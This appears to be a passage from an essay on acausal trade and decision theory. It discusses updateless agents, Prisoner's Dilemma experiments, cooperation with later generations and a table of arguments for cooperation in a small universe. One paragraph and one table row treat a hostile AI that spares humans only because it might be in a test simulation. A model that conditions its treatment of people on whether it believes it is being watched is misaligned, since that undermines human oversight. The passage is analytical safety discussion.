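An updateless agent doesn't give large universes less weight when it learns that its own is small. Suppose its prior gives half the weight to a universe where it is the only agent, and half to a universe with a million staple agents and a million other paperclip agents. If it then learns that it is alone, the condition for trade between two worlds implies that it should still make staples if this would bring it enough paperclips in the crowded universe.

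It isn't clear that making staples in the empty universe would bring the lone paperclip agent any help in the crowded one. The agents in the crowded universe trade mostly with one another. If all the paperclip agents there cooperate, the staple agents already get 50 million staples, and the lone agent can add only 50 more, so its refusal would make almost no difference to them. If they would cooperate anyway, then even an updateless agent does best with a policy of making staples except when it is alone. The weights it gives the two universes haven't changed, but it keeps its material when alone because nobody's help depends on what it does there.

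The lone agent can safely make this exception only if doing so has almost no link with anyone else's policy. Agents in the crowded universe may also be unusual in some way and tempted to make exceptions for themselves. If the lone agent's exception lowered each of the others' probability of cooperating by one in four million, it would lose as much in the crowded universe as it saved in the empty one. A lone updateless agent therefore has to decide whether being alone is a special case or one of many excuses that would end the trade if everyone used them.

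### Partners closer to home

All these agents can still cooperate in some ways that don't require another civilisation. Two copies of a program running on the same desk can still cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. People who reason alike may be able to do something similar, but Oesterheld doubts that this matters much on Earth. Earth's population is small compared with that of a large universe, and we usually have better evidence about what other people will do than our own choices provide.

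Hofstadter tried a version of his game on 20 friends and colleagues, hoping that nearly all of them would cooperate, but 14 defected. Another experiment that Oesterheld discusses, by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, is more encouraging. Players in a Prisoner's Dilemma defected 97% of the time when they knew that the other player had defected, 84% when they knew that the other had cooperated, and only 63% when they didn't know. Perhaps some of them treated their own choice as a sign of what the other player would do, although the standard explanation is that they were irrational.

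People on Earth can usually rely on contracts or reputation instead, so acausal cooperation adds most where these are missing.

Trade with later generations is also possible, but it is lopsided. An agent today can treat its choice as evidence about what its successors will do. But a successor who can look up the earlier agent's choice gains no further evidence about it by returning the favour. If the successor is an updating agent, it is like Parfit's hitchhiker after reaching the city. It might still return the favour, either hoping that its own successors will do the same for it or because it never finds out what the earlier agent chose.

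An AI would also still have a reason to cooperate in case it is in a simulation, because running one requires only a single civilisation with enough computing power. The people testing a hostile AI this way could be humans on Earth, so it may have a reason to spare them even if it is certain that there are no aliens and no other branches. But any reward they offer has to come from the same small universe, so they can't promise the AI galaxies that they will never reach.

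| Argument | Physical assumption | What remains in a small, nearly empty universe |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with distant civilisations | Infinite space, eternal inflation, endless cycles, or at least many civilisations in a finite space | Nothing for an updating agent that is sure; a bet for one that is unsure |
| Trade between quantum branches | Every quantum outcome happens | Nothing for an updating agent that is sure there is one history |
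| Rescue by species that survive AI | Other civilisations or branches, some of which succeed | Nothing for an updating AI that is sure it is alone and not simulated; an updateless AI can still count survivors in its prior |
| The wager between decision theories | Many people who face similar choices | All of it, if humanity has a long future and people should hedge |
| Trade with a partner known not to exist | None | The same weights as before, if the agent is updateless and the partner's policy depends on its own |
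| Cooperation between similar agents on Earth | None | All of it, though people can often use contracts or reputation |
| Cooperation with later generations | Humanity continues | Part of it, because successors may already know what earlier agents did |
| Cooperation in case one is simulated | One civilisation with enough computing power | Most of it, with smaller rewards |
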